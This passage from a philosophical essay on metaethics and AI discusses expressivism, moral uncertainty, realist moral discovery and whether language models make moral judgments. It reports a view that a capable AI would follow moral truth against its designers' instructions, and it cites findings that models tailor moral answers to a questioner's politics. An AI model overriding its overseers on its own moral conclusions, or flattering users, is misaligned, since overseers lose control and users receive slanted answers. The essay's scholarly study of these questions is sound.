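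Lenman and Blackburn instead explained a person's confidence in a judgment by how likely she thinks it is to survive better information or thinking. Ridge objects that people can be unsure without thinking about their own future judgments. *Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes that conflicting attitudes towards the same thing can function as doubt. This describes Holmes well if he both longs to leave and despises himself for it, but a person can also be unsure about something she has no strong feelings about.

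A more promising reply gives the judgment two parts. On Gibbard's 1990 theory, to think an act wrong is to have an attitude towards feelings such as blame and resentment. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argued that any version of the theory with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, explains that the severity of the blame represents how wrong the act is, while the strength of the attitude towards blaming represents how sure the person is. For example, somebody who is nearly certain that a white lie is slightly wrong strongly favours mild blame for it.

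Strength of approval has no natural maximum either, so Beddor replaces it with the degree to which a person plans to have these feelings. He also wants degrees of moral confidence to obey the laws of probability, as degrees of ordinary confidence should.

If this works, it also helps explain fundamental error. On Beddor's account, someone who says "I might be mistaken" expresses some confidence in the opposite view. Watson can therefore say that his belief that eating meat is wrong might be mistaken, even if no improvement to his outlook would change it. He gives some weight to the possibility that eating meat is fine and that he would still believe otherwise after every improvement, so his doubt need not be a prediction about what a wiser version of himself would believe.

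Ridge later answered that degrees of confidence don't have to be features of individual judgments. Realists commonly explain confidence by how a person would bet, where a "bet" is any risk taken for something she cares about, and Ridge argues that expressivists can do the same. James Dreier had pointed out that nobody can say what it would be to win a bet on a basic moral claim. No event settles whether Holmes ought to pack in the way that a train's arrival settles a bet on the train. Ridge thinks that realists and expressivists both face this difficulty and that both can do better than Dreier suggested.

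MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude in *Metaethical Implications* that accommodating moral uncertainty is surprisingly hard for non-cognitivists, "though perhaps not impossible". It is easier for an engineer to build a system whose weights guide its choices, but whether those weights amount to moral uncertainty depends on whether the system makes moral judgments.

### The realist's case for moral discovery

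A realist may reply that all three designs are unnecessary if a capable enough system would find out for itself what is right. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, develops this idea by comparing morality to mathematics. Humans, extraterrestrials and machines that prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result, and if moral truths are real in the same way, there is "a decent chance" that they would agree about morality too. Such a system would follow the moral truth even when it conflicted with its designers' instructions.

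An AI system might also learn about values from the nature of its own experience. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions David Pearce's view that pleasure and pain reveal what is good and bad, so any advanced system able to examine its own pleasure and pain would discover what is good and bad. The strongest realist views of this sort contradict Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

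Pure reasoning would be a third route. Kim and colleagues describe a test on which an act is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted as she does. A thief who takes a watch because she can get away with it fails the test, since if everyone did the same, shops would install security and she could no longer get away with it. Yet a hyperplan can require stealing watches whenever one can get away with it, whoever one is. If everyone stole, the plan would merely stop applying. The plan is nasty but coherent, so the system could reject it only by accepting the test as a moral principle.

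Even if realism is true and some such route succeeds, the system still has to act on what it finds. Sekatskaya herself says that recognising an obligation differs from being necessitated to fulfil it. A system that aims only to sell train tickets could add every moral truth to its world model, answer every question about Holmes correctly, and still advise whatever sells the most tickets. The realist could reply that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, but she would then need an argument that the system has not fully grasped the truths it states correctly.

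For an expressivist, a system that concludes that Holmes ought to pack already has a plan, so it needs little more in order to act, but it cannot reach that conclusion from the facts alone. Realists can better explain how a machine might discover what is right, while expressivists can better explain why it would care.

Some recent writers think it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about a superintelligence turning the earth into paperclips wrongly assume an absolute separation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can't assume without argument that a superintelligent system would have only a primitive grasp of morality or of its instructions. When its author asked a chatbot whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, the chatbot said no and gave good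 moral reasons.

A system that learns from human writing may well acquire knowledge and something like human values together. The expressivist claims only that the same knowledge is compatible with different plans, and that claim leaves open how often training will produce each combination. The chatbot's answer is good evidence that it can predict what a decent person would say, but weaker evidence of how it would act if given a laboratory.

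Worley asks what designers should assume when they don't know whether moral facts exist. If they wrongly assume that such facts exist, the system may mistake an arbitrary principle for one. In another of Worley's cases, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. A system that takes the Golden Rule for a fact might reason that Alice wouldn't want others to eat cake and Bob wouldn't want others to eat pie, and so deny cake to Alice and pie to Bob. Worley therefore recommends that the system stay undecided about moral facts. This makes it less likely to override people because of a principle it has mistaken for a fact, but it still needs norms for dividing the cake in the meantime, which its uncertainty doesn't supply.

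### Whether a language model makes moral judgments

Current language models can produce sentences such as "Holmes ought to pack". Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, denies that this is moral reasoning. He holds that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can derive the moral principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. He thinks current models only predict the next word of a moral sentence, or follow values that their engineers chose.

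On Lu's account, an AI system could have moral principles of its own without consciousness or feelings. He compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on human-designed rules and massive calculation, with AlphaGo, which played novel Go moves that professionals went on to study. We credit AlphaGo with insight into Go because that best explains how it plays, and Lu thinks we could one day have similar grounds for saying that a system has its own moral principles.

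Lu's conditions seem too strict as requirements for making moral judgments. Most people take their principles from parents and neighbours and never derive them, yet they judge that cruelty is wrong. We also can't tell what goes on inside a model just from the fact that engineers trained it to predict words. The conditions fit better with Lu's own topic of when a system's ethics belongs to the system and not to its makers.

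*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of moral competence. Current models lack it in the stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The weaker sense is the capacity to pick out morally relevant considerations and produce fitting judgments, which tests can measure. But people who rate a model's answers highly are judging its output, and their ratings don't show that the model understands morality.

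An expressivist would ask whether the system has a state that works like a plan. A system that only predicts moral sentences is like an atheist who can state a monastery's rule without accepting it. Lu's account of intention, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is close to what an expressivist would look for, because it describes intentions as states that organise action over time and involve a commitment to carry it out.

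The evidence on consistency counts somewhat against the view that current models make moral judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites findings that models' verdicts on cases don't always match the principles they endorse, and that models tend to fit their moral justifications to the questioner's apparent politics. People do both and still make moral judgments, but fitting the answer to the questioner is what we would expect from a system that predicts what each person wants to hear. If a system instead told everyone who asked that Holmes ought to pack, and when in charge of his affairs booked the train and turned down invitations that would keep him at home, an expressivist would have good reason to say that it had made a judgment and not just predicted one.
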